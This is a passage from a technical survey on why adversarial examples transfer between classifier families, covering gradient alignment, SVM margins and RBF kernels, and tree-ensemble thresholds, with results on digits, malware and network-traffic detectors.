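The published digit figures fit this quite well. The linear SVMs have same-setting alignments of 0.14 and 0.88, so the predicted alignment for the mixed pair is √(0.14 × 0.88) ≈ 0.35. The measured values are 0.32 and 0.35, depending on which model is the surrogate. For logistic regression the prediction is 0.36 and the measurements are 0.35 and 0.37, and for the networks they are 0.72 and 0.68. Strong regularisation shrinks n, and a surrogate with little noise of its own aligns better with any target that shares s.

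The same calculation can separate noise from a real difference between families. For the low-complexity linear and RBF SVMs on the digits, it predicts an alignment of 0.87 and the measured value is 0.83, so the kernel made little difference to the direction. For the linear SVM and the ridge classifier, it predicts 0.64 on the digits, where the measured value is about 0.5, and 0.62 on the malware, where the measured values are between 0.12 and 0.15. The two learning methods therefore found different directions on the malware, and more training data would probably not have aligned them.

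In these experiments, regularisation changed the loss variance and the alignment together, so the better transfer from low-variance surrogates may come from their better alignment alone.

### Limits of the linear account

Demontis and colleagues warn against comparing gradient sizes across learning methods. On the digits, the high-complexity logistic model had the largest gradients, but the ridge classifier and the linear SVM made more errors under direct attack. Multiplying every weight of an SVM and its constant b by ten makes the gradient ten times as large, but it also multiplies every score by ten, so no label changes. A large gradient indicates vulnerability only when it is large relative to the scores an attack has to change. Gradient size can therefore explain why one SVM is more vulnerable than another trained in the same way, but it can't rank SVMs against networks.

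Decision trees have no useful gradient, so the formula cannot explain why adversarial examples transfer to them. It predicts no increase in their loss, but the random forests trained on digits misclassified around half of the transferred examples at ε = 1.

The linear approximation also becomes less accurate as the budget ε grows, because the gradient of a curved loss changes as the input moves. If moving the input by a distance d changes the gradient by at most βd, the linear estimate can be wrong by up to βε²/2. In the example with the target gradient (4, −3), let β = 10. At ε = 0.1, the error is at most 0.05, a tenth of the estimated loss increase of 0.50 from a direct attack. At ε = 1, the error can reach 5, which equals the estimated increase from a direct attack, so a perturbation with zero alignment might still succeed.

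At ε = 5, most success rates in the digit matrix were close to 100%. Attacks transferred 83% of the time even between two high-complexity linear SVMs with an alignment of only 0.14. This agrees with the linear account, in which such an attack has the same effect as a direct attack with ε = 5 × 0.14 = 0.7. A direct attack with ε = 1 already succeeded 96% of the time.

An attacker can't compute the alignment in advance, because it requires the target's gradient. What the attacker can use is the finding about regularisation.

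### Shared adversarial subspaces

Alignment compares one direction on each model. Tramèr and colleagues asked how many different directions fool a model, and how many of those also fool another model. The more directions fool both, the less precisely the attacker needs to choose one.

Only a limited number of orthogonal directions can each raise the loss by a given amount. A unit step whose cosine with the gradient is α raises the loss by a fraction α of the largest possible increase. The squared cosines of orthogonal directions add up to at most 1, so at most 1/α² orthogonal directions can each achieve the fraction α. If a fifth of the largest increase is enough to flip the label, up to 25 orthogonal directions can each flip it. Tramèr and colleagues also show how to construct a set of that size.

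On MNIST, with an ℓ2 budget of 5, the construction produced an average of 44 separate adversarial directions per digit for a fully connected network, and 25 of these also fooled a second, deeper network. A random perturbation from the space spanned by the directions, called an adversarial subspace, fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89% of the time. For two convolutional networks, the attack produced 15 directions, of which only 2 transferred, and random combinations fooled the target 63% of the time.

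Under the linear account, the number of directions grows roughly with the square of the budget ε, so halving the budget cuts the number to about a quarter. The figure of 25 dimensions, out of a possible 784, comes from two particular networks and a generous budget.

Transfer also depends on the attack. A different method, which searched only the region around each digit where the surrogate is exactly linear, found an adversarial example for 93% of the digits. Only 17% of these examples transferred, compared with 95% of those from a second-order version of the gradient attack.

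On a version of the Drebin data with 1,000 features, the researchers looked for separate groups of at most ten features, where changing any one group was enough to fool a network. They found an average of 42 such groups per app, 22 of which transferred. Removing a few exploitable features would therefore not stop the attack.

*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports similar measurements on ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks. In higher-dimensional subspaces, the distance to the boundary varies more between random directions, so a large subspace can contain both very efficient and rather inefficient attacks.

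### Boundaries that lie close together

An adversarial example transfers only if it crosses the target's boundary as well as the surrogate's. Tramèr and colleagues measured the gap between these boundaries for logistic regression, a linear SVM and a neural network, along straight lines from each digit. Each line ran towards an adversarial example, the nearest digit of another class or a random input.

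For most pairs of models, the gap between their decision boundaries was smaller than the distance from the digit to either boundary, in all three kinds of direction. For instance, the logistic regression boundary was about 4 units away in the direction of another class, and the other models' boundaries lay within 1 unit of it. The gaps were much larger in the adversarial directions when the SVM was the source, and the researchers suspect this was because of how their SVM handled ten classes.

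An adversarial example had to move 1.64 units to reach the source network's decision boundary and, on average, another 0.32 to reach the target network's. Adversarial training of the target increased this gap to 0.63, for a total of 2.27, well below the attack's limit of 5. The training had moved the boundary much less than the target's resistance to direct attacks suggested, so those attacks had mostly failed because the target's gradient had become misleading.

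### When models share no weakness

Tramèr and colleagues then tested the hypothesis that any two accurate but vulnerable models must share adversarial examples. They began with a perturbation that needs no surrogate model. To disguise a 3 as a 7, for example, they shifted the image by an ℓ2 distance of 4 in the direction from the average 3 to the average 7. People could still read the digits easily.

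| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

Since the perturbation comes from the data alone, the shared weakness must come partly from the task. A theorem in the same paper gives conditions on the data under which this shift fools every accurate model of a given form. The quadratic and fully connected models met these conditions. The convolutional network did not, and it was the most resistant.

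On ordinary 3s and 7s, adversarial examples transferred between the linear and the quadratic model more than 60% of the time. In the next experiment, the researchers altered two pixels in the centre of every image, giving them opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7. Neither pixel is informative alone, so the linear model ignored them, but their product identifies the digit perfectly and the quadratic model relied on it. Switching the two pixels to the other digit's pattern fooled only the quadratic model, and the usual perturbations fooled only the linear one. Both models remained accurate and easy to attack, but adversarial examples no longer transferred in either direction.

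The experiment refutes the general hypothesis, although its images are artificial and real data need not contain such a neat pattern. It also shows that model families can differ because one can use a pattern that another cannot represent. On Drebin, the ridge classifier and the SVM came to rely on different features even though both are linear.

### Smoothness and later revisions

Later theory has kept gradient alignment but given more weight to curvature. *TRS* (2021), which trains groups of networks to share fewer weaknesses, proves lower and upper bounds on the probability of transfer. The lower bound has roughly the form C − k√(1 − R), where R is now the worst alignment over all inputs, so it rises with alignment, as in the linear account. Gradients at right angles guarantee low transfer only if the models are also smooth, meaning that their gradients change slowly. Otherwise, two very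 wiggly boundaries can run close together while their gradients point in different directions nearly everywhere. For real networks, a bound based on the worst input is likely to be very loose, so it is more useful for identifying the relevant quantities than for predicting a transfer rate.

The advice to regularise the surrogate strongly has needed more revision. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, studied surrogates with increasing amounts of adversarial training. A little improved transfer, but a lot reduced it, even though the models kept getting smoother. They argue that adversarial training also lowers the surrogate's alignment with ordinary targets, probably because it changes the data the surrogate learns from. Common ways of altering training images, such as blending two images or cutting out patches, also lowered the alignment and produced worse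 surrogates.

This conflicts only partly with the earlier experiments. In the simple model above, a penalty on large weights mainly reduces the noise n, while adversarial training also changes s, the part the surrogate should share with the target.

Which effect is stronger depends on the data and the models. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, used a multi-step FGSM attack with momentum and found opposite results on two image datasets. On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, examples made on an adversarially trained surrogate fooled four ordinary networks 76.0% of the time on average, compared with 44.0% for examples made on an ordinary surrogate. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the success rate was 83.9% for an ordinary surrogate and 29.1% and 24.9% for two adversarially trained ones.

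New evidence also suggests that gradient alignment at the original input is not enough to explain how attacks with many steps transfer. *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026), a study of attacks on radar, followed four attacks for 20 steps on one network and compared its gradients with those of three targets. For all four attacks, alignment rose during roughly the first eight steps and then fell considerably. The attack with the best alignment did not transfer best.

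*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traces the shared directions to patterns in the data that predict the label well but that people don't notice and a small change can reverse. Any learning method might pick up such a pattern, so this explanation could cover transfer between model families. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cause inside neural networks. A network often represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts overlap and a change to one disturbs others. Networks trained on similar data develop similar overlaps, which could explain transfer between networks, but not from a network to an SVM that works directly on the pixels.

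In either case, transfer requires the models to share an input space. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) attacked image classifiers by altering a network's internal representation instead of the image. These attacks worked as well as ordinary ones on the network they were made for, but they did not transfer. Two classifiers receive the same pixels, but each learns its own internal coordinates, so a direction in one network's coordinates generally means nothing in the other's.

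## Support vector machines: margins, kernels and one-way transfer

A linear SVM has the same gradient everywhere, so the linear estimate of an attack's effect is exact, and the size of the change needed to cause a misclassification is easy to calculate. The calculation shows that the wide margin sought in SVM training gives only partial protection.

### What the margin measures

The distance from an input to a flat boundary is the absolute value of its score divided by the size of the weight vector. The attacker's norm determines how to measure that size, as follows from the worst-case changes that Demontis and colleagues derive. The last column uses the earlier example, with weights (2, −1, 1) and a score of 0.3.

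| Norm of the change | Divide the score by | Distance in the example |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | The straight-line length of w | 0.3 / 2.45 ≈ 0.12 |
| ℓ∞ | The sum of the absolute weights | 0.3 / 4 = 0.075 |
| ℓ1 | The largest absolute weight | 0.3 / 2 = 0.15 |

As before, an ℓ∞ attack changes every feature, and an ℓ1 attack changes only the one with the largest weight.

A standard SVM widens the ℓ2 margin by keeping the ℓ2 norm of its weight vector w small. It does not directly control the sum of the absolute weights, which determines the ℓ∞ margin. The ℓ∞ distance to the boundary equals the ℓ2 distance if only one weight is nonzero, and is smaller by a factor of √n if all n weights have the same size. With 784 pixels that factor is 28, so a boundary 2.8 away in the ℓ2 norm may be only 0.1 away in the ℓ∞ norm. An SVM that penalises the sum of the absolute weights would widen the ℓ∞ margin instead.

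The margin also describes only the training data. A new input can lie closer to the boundary than any support vector, and a soft-margin SVM allows even some training points inside the margin.

A wider margin forces an attacker to change the input more. In *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, Han and Rubinstein attacked linear SVMs for ten digits and succeeded every time. They needed an average ℓ1 change of about 28 with C = 1,000 and about 18 with C = 20,000, which gives a narrower margin.

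### A 2026 comparison with logistic regression and a random forest

*Security Evaluation of Classical Machine Learning Models Under Poisoning, Evasion, and Model Extraction Attacks* (2026), a preprint from July, shows how thin the ℓ∞ margin can be. The researchers trained three kinds of model on up to 15,000 images and attacked them with FGSM and PGD. These are the robust accuracies under FGSM, in percent, averaged over three runs:

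| Data and budget ε | Logistic regression | Linear SVM | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no attack | 91.3 | 90.5 | 94.3 |
| MNIST, 0.02 | 77.7 | 54.3 | 57.5 |
| MNIST, 0.05 | 34.8 | 10.7 | 41.6 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | 2.6 | 0.5 | 28.8 |
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 35.6 | 32.5 | 41.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.001 | 24.0 | 7.3 | 41.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 40.3 |

The attacks on logistic regression and the SVM are direct. The forest was tested only on examples crafted against a separate logistic regression surrogate, so its column can't be compared with the other two. The forest's accuracy on CIFAR-10 barely changed, which shows that these examples did not transfer at these tiny perturbation budgets, but a direct attack might have lowered it far more.

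On CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 features, a budget of 0.001 removed most of the SVM's accuracy. This budget is about a quarter of one brightness level in an ordinary image file, so the change would disappear if the attacker saved the image as one. The SVM also lost accuracy faster than logistic regression on both data sets, despite its maximum-margin training. But the researchers used C = 5 for both models, which may not regularise them equally strongly, so a different C might change which one lost accuracy faster.

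PGD was slightly less effective than FGSM against the SVM, which kept 14.3% accuracy under PGD and 10.7% under FGSM on MNIST at ε = 0.05. The preprint suggests that this is because the gradient vanishes after an input crosses the boundary. That is doubtful, because the hinge loss is flat only on the correct side of the boundary. With ten classes, successive PGD steps may instead have pushed the input towards different wrong digits and partly cancelled each other out. In any case, the SVM's higher accuracy under PGD is due to a weaker attack and isn't evidence of robustness.

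The preprint also tested how easily an attacker can copy each model from its labels. With 1,000 ordinary MNIST images as queries, the copy of the SVM agreed with the original 88% of the time, and with 10,000 it agreed 93%. Attackers therefore don't need specially constructed queries to imitate a linear SVM on digits.

### Regularisation as protection against bounded changes

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that a regularised linear SVM is also a robust one, in a precise but limited sense. They consider the SVM that minimises

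c‖w‖ + Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))

where a larger c means stronger regularisation. Now remove the penalty c‖w‖ and let an adversary shift the training points so as to make the total hinge loss as large as possible. The sizes of all the shifts together may add up to at most c. Minimising this worst-case loss gives exactly the same classifier.

Shifting a point by a distance d raises its hinge loss by at most d‖w‖, so an adversary with a total budget of c can add at most c‖w‖. If no hyperplane separates the training data, every candidate classifier misclassifies at least one point, and that point's hinge loss rises at the full rate. The adversary can use the whole budget on that point and add exactly c‖w‖.

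The proof requires this non-separability, and the penalty must suit the norm used to measure the shift. Penalising the ℓ2 norm of w protects against ℓ2 shifts, and penalising the sum of the weights' absolute values protects against ℓ∞ shifts.

The adversary in the theorem is much weaker than an attacker who can change every input. With c = 10 and 10,000 training points, the average shift is only 0.001 per point. If the adversary can move each point by 0.1, the shifts can add up to 1,000, so c must be at least 1,000 for the SVM's objective to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The theorem also covers only the loss on training data, so it doesn't guarantee the label of any new input.

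The result carries over only partly to kernel SVMs, because the shifts are then in the space the kernel maps the data into. With an RBF kernel, the mapped training points are always separable, and the penalised loss is an upper bound on the worst case rather than equal to it. Xu and colleagues also relate this space to the input space. Changing an input by an ℓ2 distance d moves its mapped version by √(2 − 2exp(−γd²)). For d = 1, this is 0.14 when γ = 0.01 and 0.89 when γ = 0.5. A larger γ therefore gives a weaker guarantee if the weights have the same norm, although gradient attacks can easily make the SVM look more robust as γ grows.

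### Why RBF SVMs can look safer than they are

An RBF SVM with one feature might have a positive support vector at 0 and a negative one at 6, with equal weights and b = 0. Its boundary is then at 3 for any γ. Suppose an attacker wants to change the label of a positive input at −0.5.

With γ = 0.01, both support vectors affect the score there. Moving right lowers it, and the attack reaches the boundary. With γ = 1, the negative support vector is too far away to matter, so the quickest way to lower the score is to move left, away from the positive one. At −3 the score has fallen from 0.78 to about 0.0001, but it never becomes negative, so the attack fails even though the boundary is just as close as before. Larger steps would not help, because they would also move away from the boundary.

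Biggio and colleagues saw signs of this in 2013. Their plain gradient attack had to add more keywords to evade RBF SVMs than linear ones, but also steering it towards known harmless files made it more effective against the RBF SVM with γ = 1. Part of that SVM's apparent security therefore came from the plain attack moving in a poor direction.

Part of it may have been real, however. If a classifier labels only a small region around the harmless files as harmless, an attacker has to imitate those files closely, which may be impossible if the attacker's file must still contain a working exploit. Biggio and colleagues suggest building detectors this way, although they expect it to cause more false alarms.

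Han and Rubinstein measured the effect of γ on RBF SVMs that separate two digits. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the label within 30 steps. These are the results for 3s and 4s:

| γ | Accuracy without attack | 3 changed to 4 | 4 changed to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.035 | 99.6% | 76.0% | 98.1% |
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 53.4% | 82.5% |
| 0.125 | 99.5% | 14.8% | 11.8% |
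| 0.5 | 99.8% | 5.3% | 1.6% |

The success rate fell sharply, while accuracy hardly changed, at about the point where the gap between the two classes' support vectors became wide relative to the kernel's reach, as in the one-feature example. The perturbations were often large, though. When Han and Rubinstein limited the total ℓ1 change to 39.2 and the change per pixel to 0.3, only 34.5% of the attacks on 3s worked even at γ = 0.01, compared with 12.5% at γ = 0.125.

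They then tried a different attack on SVMs for all ten digits. It lowers the ratio of the current class's score to the second-highest score, rather than just lowering the current class's score. If each score comes from a single support vector, this moves the input in the direction from the current class's support vector to the second-highest class's, however small both scores are. At γ = 0.5, the success rate rose from about 24% to 100% with almost the same average ℓ1 change, so the earlier attack's low success rate did not mean the SVMs were robust to changes of that size.

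On USPS, another set of handwritten digits, the ratio attack raised the success rate only from 38% to 71%, because the second-highest score was always negative. The attack can't be used with two classes, since the two scores are then exact opposites and their ratio is always −1. The low rates in the table therefore can't be checked this way, and some of that resistance could be genuine.

Transfer attacks expose the same problem. Han and Rubinstein trained five of these ten-digit RBF SVMs on separate sets of 10,000 images, then used each as a surrogate to attack the others with the ratio attack. Between 65% and 72% of the transferred attacks succeeded, compared with 24% of direct attacks by ordinary gradient descent. They counted an attack as successful if the target misclassified any of the 15 successive versions of an image, so an attacker who can submit only one version would do worse.

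Demontis and colleagues' results for RBF SVMs are less likely to have this flaw. They used γ = 0.01 on digits, a value at which gradients remain useful. They also started each attack on a nonlinear model from a second point, which they obtained by moving the input towards a random example of the other class.

### A direction that fools every linear separator

Margins describe how far an attacker must move a point to get it misclassified. *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos, 2018) shows that, for linear models, the maximum-margin weight vector, w*, gives a direction that also works on models the attacker hasn't seen. Moving a positive training point far enough against w*, or a negative one far enough along it, fools every linear classifier that separates the same data.

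The proof uses the fact that, up to a constant factor, w* is a weighted average of the positive support vectors minus a weighted average of the negative ones. Any linear classifier that separates the data gives the first average a positive score and the second a negative score, so its score rises along w*. Moving an input far enough in the opposite direction therefore makes its score negative.

The theorem guarantees a shared direction, but it does not guarantee that a small perturbation is enough for every point. For each separating classifier, at least one training point changes its label after a move only slightly longer than the distance from the maximum-margin boundary to its nearest training point, but other points may have to move much further. Suppose the positive points are (1, 0) and (1, 10) and the negative points are (−1, 0) and (−1, −10). Then w* points along the first feature,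 and the maximum-margin distance is 1. A classifier with weights (0.1, 1) and b = 0 also separates the data, but the point (1, 10) has to move more than 101 units against w* before this classifier gets it wrong.

Charles and colleagues extend the result to two linear classifiers trained on separate samples of n points from the same source. If each model classifies most of its own sample confidently, there is very probably one direction that works on both models for at least

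(1 − 2ρ)n − 2BR√n − 4√(n ln n)

points from each sample. Here ρ is the share of points that a model doesn't classify confidently, B limits the length of its weight vector and R limits the length of the inputs. With n = 10,000, ρ = 0.05 and BR = 10, this comes to about 5,800 points. Transfer between linear SVMs is therefore no accident of one training set, although the theorem again sets no budget.

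### From networks to linear models, but not back

The same paper proves a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of max(0, ·) units and no negative weights in the output layer. Such a network labels an input positive if the weighted sum of the units' outputs exceeds a threshold. The inputs it labels negative form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays inside the region.

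Any negative input leaves the negative region if it moves far enough in the direction from a negative training point to a positive one. The region is convex, so it is the set of points that satisfy a collection of linear constraints. The positive point violates at least one of these constraints, and moving in this direction brings every negative input closer to violating the same one. The direction depends only on the two training points, so it works on every network of this type that classifies them correctly. It also works on every linear classifier that does so, because the negative side of a hyperplane is convex too.

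The reverse need not hold. Take positive points at (−1, 1) and (1, 1) and a negative point at (0, −1). The direction w* is straight up. A network of the required type can label a point positive when its first feature is at least 0.5 in absolute value, which classifies all three correctly. Its negative region is a vertical strip, and moving the negative point upwards never takes it out. (The network printed in the paper's own counterexample labels all three points negative, but this one makes the argument work.)

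This asymmetry concerns the particular directions used in the proofs, and attacks on networks don't always transfer to linear models. In the same example, the shortest attack on the network moves the negative point sideways by 0.5, which has no effect on the maximum-margin classifier. The most natural attack on the maximum-margin classifier doesn't fool the network either. Most real networks also have negative output weights, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

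### The experiment with 50 SVMs and 50 networks

Charles and colleagues then tested transfer in both directions on MNIST. They trained 50 linear SVMs and 50 small neural networks, each on 10,000 random training images. For every model and every ℓ∞ budget from 0.01 to 0.40, they attacked 1,000 test images with 40 steps of projected gradient ascent. They also added random perturbations as a control. They then measured the average accuracy of the SVMs and the networks on each type of altered image.

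SVMs and neural networks both largely withstood the random noise. Examples made on networks fooled SVMs far more often than noise did, though less often than examples made on SVMs. Examples made on SVMs fooled networks only slightly more often than noise did, but examples made on networks did transfer to other networks.

Linear SVMs may be easier to fool. Charles and colleagues lean toward this explanation, linking the result to earlier evidence that models able to represent more complex functions resist attacks better. Another possibility is that attacks built on a linear surrogate transfer poorly, because the surrogate's gradient for a given digit score is the same for every image, while a network's gradient varies with the image and can reflect patterns that no linear model represents.

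The linear account of transfer suggests that gradient alignment and distance to the decision boundary both matter. The cosine between two gradients is the same whichever model is the surrogate, so poor alignment can't explain a one-way result by itself, but it can if the two targets' boundaries are at different distances from the input. Suppose the perturbation budget is 2, the alignment is 0.3 between an SVM and a network and 0.7 between two networks, and the boundary is 0.5 away for the SVM and 1.2 away for each network. A transferred example moves towards the target's boundary by the budget times the alignment. Between the SVM and a network this is 0.6, which is enough to fool the SVM but not the network. Between two networks it is 1.4, which is enough to fool either one. These numbers are invented and use the ℓ2 norm for simplicity, but they reproduce the pattern.

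Adversarial examples of that size transferred successfully between networks, so the networks were not too robust to be fooled by them. The SVM examples must therefore have changed the inputs in directions that were less effective against the networks.

It is less clear whether this is true of SVMs in general. Charles and colleagues don't report how strongly they regularised their SVMs, and in tests by Demontis and colleagues, strong regularisation made linear SVMs at least as good as networks as surrogates. An SVM that takes a network's image features as input is also a different surrogate from one that takes pixels. A new experiment could help separate the causes by testing the same networks on adversarial examples crafted on weakly and strongly regularised SVMs, and reporting the success of direct attacks beside the transfer rates.

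## Tree ensembles: thresholds, and dense or sparse changes

An RBF SVM with a large γ can look robust because its gradient is too small to guide an attack. A tree ensemble has no usable gradient, so it is even easier to mistake for a robust model. A transfer attack avoids this problem because it needs only the surrogate's gradient.

### A missing gradient can hide weaknesses

Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, attacked boosted trees with two methods that need only the trees' scores. The first, ZOO, estimates a gradient by changing one feature at a time slightly and measuring the change in the loss. The second, Square Attack, tries larger random changes and keeps those that raise the loss. Both had ℓ∞ budgets of up to 0.3 on features with a standard deviation of 1. On a data set of phishing web addresses, the trees were 98.1% accurate without an attack. Averaged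 over the budgets, their accuracy was 98.0% under ZOO and 36.2% under Square Attack.

ZOO failed because a tiny change rarely moves an input out of its box. The loss stays the same, so the estimated gradient is zero and the attack moves in an effectively random direction. Extra computation doesn't help. In a separate test on the same data, the trees' average accuracy was 92.0% whether ZOO took 20 steps or 200.

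A transferred example has more in common with Square Attack. It comes with a ready-made change, often one large enough to cross several thresholds.

### Thresholds close to common values

In the digit experiment of Demontis and colleagues, both random forests had 30 trees and, before any attack, a 2% error rate in telling 8s from 9s. The table shows the error rates, in percent, on adversarial examples made using the strongly regularised linear SVM.

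| ℓ2 budget | Forest, no depth limit | Forest, depth 8 | RBF SVM, strongly regularised | Network, strongly regularised | Linear SVM, weakly regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 54 | 7 | 14 | 28 |
| 2 | 56 | 57 | 50 | 59 | 80 |
| 5 | 75 | 73 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

At a budget of 1, the forests were by far the easiest targets. All ten surrogates raised their error to between 43% and 54%, while no other target's error exceeded 28%. At a budget of 5, the forests were the hardest targets and the only ones that still classified some of these examples correctly.

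Demontis and colleagues examined the trees to find the cause. One node tested whether a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002, and labelled the image an 8 if it was and a 9 if it wasn't. The attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028, a change invisible to a person but 14 times the threshold. Training chooses such thresholds from the values that occur in the data. If a pixel is black in most 9s and bright in most 8s, a threshold just above black separates the classes well, and ordinary training doesn't favour one halfway between black and bright.

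An attacker needs only a very small perturbation to cross such a threshold. An ℓ2 budget of 1 spread evenly over 784 pixels changes each pixel by 1/28, or about 0.036.

This may also explain why the forests' error stayed around 50%. If faint grey in normally black pixels makes a forest classify an image as an 8, it gets almost every 9 wrong but still gets the 8s right. About half of the test images are then misclassified, and a slightly larger budget changes little. Separate error rates for the two digits would test this. Random noise would be another check, because it also brightens black pixels. If noise caused as many errors, the forests' high error at a budget of 1 would have little to do with what the surrogate had learned.

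In the July 2026 comparison from the last section, transferred examples greatly reduced a forest's accuracy on MNIST at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.02, but hardly affected a forest on CIFAR-10 at 0.01. This could be because CIFAR-10's colour photographs have far fewer pixels at exactly zero than MNIST's digits.

### Why the malware forests held up

On Android malware, where the attacker adds yes-or-no features to a malicious app, Demontis and colleagues found the opposite. Without an attack, the forests missed 5% of malicious apps. When the attacker added 30 features chosen using the strongly regularised linear SVM, the forests missed 11%, while the weakly regularised linear SVM missed 94% and the strongly regularised network 90%. The best surrogate against the forests, a strongly regularised RBF SVM, raised their miss rates only to 15% and 13%. Features chosen using the weakly regularised ridge classifier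 made the malware slightly easier for the forests to detect, lowering their miss rates to 3% and 2%.

Demontis and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of features each attack changes. In each tree, a dense ℓ2 change very probably alters at least one feature tested along the input's path, but most trees never test the few features that a sparse ℓ1 change alters.

As a rough calculation, suppose an image takes one path through each of 30 trees, and each path tests 8 of the 784 pixels. If the attacker changes 10 random pixels, each path has about a 10% chance of testing at least one of them, so the attack touches about 3 of the 30 paths. Changing every pixel touches all 30. The attacker would have to change about 65 random pixels to touch 15 paths, enough for a tie if the forest was unanimous.

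These are upper limits on the damage, because changing a feature that a path tests doesn't necessarily change the path. The new value has to cross the threshold, and the leaf at the end of the new path has to predict the wrong class. With yes-or-no features, every change to a tested feature crosses the threshold. But if each path tests 20 of the 5,000 malware features, 30 random additions change a tested feature on only 3 or 4 of the 30 paths, on average.

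An attacker who picks important features does much better than one who picks at random. In the digit example, a random pixel lies on 0.3 of the 30 paths on average, while ten pixels that each lie on three paths, with no overlap, would touch all 30. Ensembles tend to reuse some features, and Cascioli and colleagues relied on this to speed up their attacks. An attacker who can inspect the forest can find these features directly, but one with only a surrogate has to hope that the features with the largest weights in the surrogate also matter to the forest.

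The two experiments differ in more than the number of changed features. The malware features are yes-or-no, so they have no threshold just above a common value, and the attacker could add features but not remove them. Running a sparse and a dense attack on the same digit forest would show how much of the reversal comes from density alone. Demontis and colleagues also did not attack the forests directly, so the low miss rates may partly reflect surrogates that relied on the wrong features.

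### The smallest change that fools each model

Kantchelian and colleagues did attack tree ensembles directly, and they compared the results with other families. Seven classifiers had to tell handwritten 2s from 6s:

- boosted trees (1,000 trees of depth 4);
- a random forest (80 trees of depth up to 22);
- two logistic regression models, one penalising the ℓ1 norm of its weights and the other the ℓ2 norm;
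- an RBF SVM;
- a network with three hidden layers;
- a model that gives each class the highest score from 30 linear classifiers.

The logistic models had a test error of 1.5%, and the other models had errors of 0.20% to 0.25%. For 100 images that every model classified correctly, the researchers looked for the smallest change that would flip the label. They measured the size of each change by the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms and by the number of changed pixels (ℓ0).

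The two tree ensembles had excellent accuracy but were the least robust by all four measures. Negligible changes under ℓ1 and ℓ2 were enough to fool them. The RBF SVM appeared to be the hardest to fool.

The solver found the true minimum for every model except the network and the RBF SVM, so the trees really were less robust than the logistic models and the combination of linear classifiers. The real gap between the trees and the other two models could be narrower, because the search on those two was not exact. The RBF SVM's first place is especially doubtful because its γ was 0.04, in the range where Han and Rubinstein's plain gradient attack had already begun to fail.

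The ℓ0 result shows that sparse changes easily fool tree ensembles when the attacker chooses them using the ensemble itself. The malware forests, by contrast, had faced only sparse changes chosen using other models.

The minimum change is the distance to the nearest part of the decision boundary. An adversarial example made on another model may change the input in a different direction, so this distance also doesn't predict whether the example will transfer.

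### Random forests and boosted trees

The evidence is mixed on whether random forests or boosted trees, which combine their trees very differently, are consistently more robust. Rajhans and Khawarev ran Square Attack on both types with four security data sets. The table shows percent accuracy averaged over ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 0.3.

| Data | Random forest | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | 79.3 | 36.2 |
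| UNSW-NB15 (network traffic) | 18.4 | 29.9 |
| NF-ToN-IoT (traffic of connected devices) | 48.2 | 46.0 |
| HIKARI-2021 (encrypted traffic) | 49.2 | 43.8 |

The forest was far more robust on the phishing data and less robust on UNSW-NB15, where its accuracy fell almost to zero at budgets above 0.167. The other two gaps are small, and all the figures come from single runs on 300 examples.

The ranking also depends on the attack. HopSkipJump uses only the predicted labels and searches along the decision boundary. Under this attack on UNSW-NB15, the forest averaged 84.4% accuracy and the boosted trees 80.6%. By this test, the forest is slightly more robust and both models look safe.

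In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) tested ordinary forests and boosted trees on six data sets with an exact robustness check, whose result doesn't depend on how strong an attack is. The forests had higher robust accuracy on five data sets, but they were also more accurate on all six before any attack. When robust accuracy is divided by clean accuracy, the boosted trees kept a larger share of their correct answers on four data sets, and the two types were practically equal on a fifth. I wouldn't choose between forests and boosted trees on robustness without testing both on the data in question.

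### What an exact check can prove today

The exact method of Kantchelian and colleagues is still in use ten years later, usually for an easier problem. The solver checks whether any change within a fixed size limit fools the ensemble, rather than finding the smallest change that does. If it proves that no such change exists, the prediction is certified as robust within that limit.

Gerlach and colleagues measured how long this takes with a free solver on one processor core. Checking a whole test set took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending mainly on the data. Boosted trees were about ten times faster to check than most forests. The time rose steeply with the depth and number of trees, apparently exponentially, so a large enough ensemble is still impractical to check. Even so, the ability to run exact checks is one of the clearest practical advantages of trees, because such checks are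 generally impractical for modern neural networks of any useful size.

The checks also suggested that deeper forests are more vulnerable, since smaller changes fooled them on the larger and more complex data sets. The number of trees had no clear effect.

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) applied the exact method to detectors of network attacks and found trees surprisingly robust. The attacker could change 42 of 82 features, such as the size and timing of the packets sent, but not the server's replies or the protocol flags. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 on standardised features, the solver certified at least 99.8% of the attacks for a random forest and practically all of them for boosted trees. Even at 0.5, a budget that typically multiplies a feature by five, it certified at least 98.8% for the random forest and 99.3% for the boosted trees.

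Zaro made FGSM and PGD examples on a small network and tested how well they transferred to four detectors. At a budget of 0.5, the random forest and the boosted trees still detected at least 99.9% of the attacks, while a convolutional network detected 75.8% of the PGD examples.

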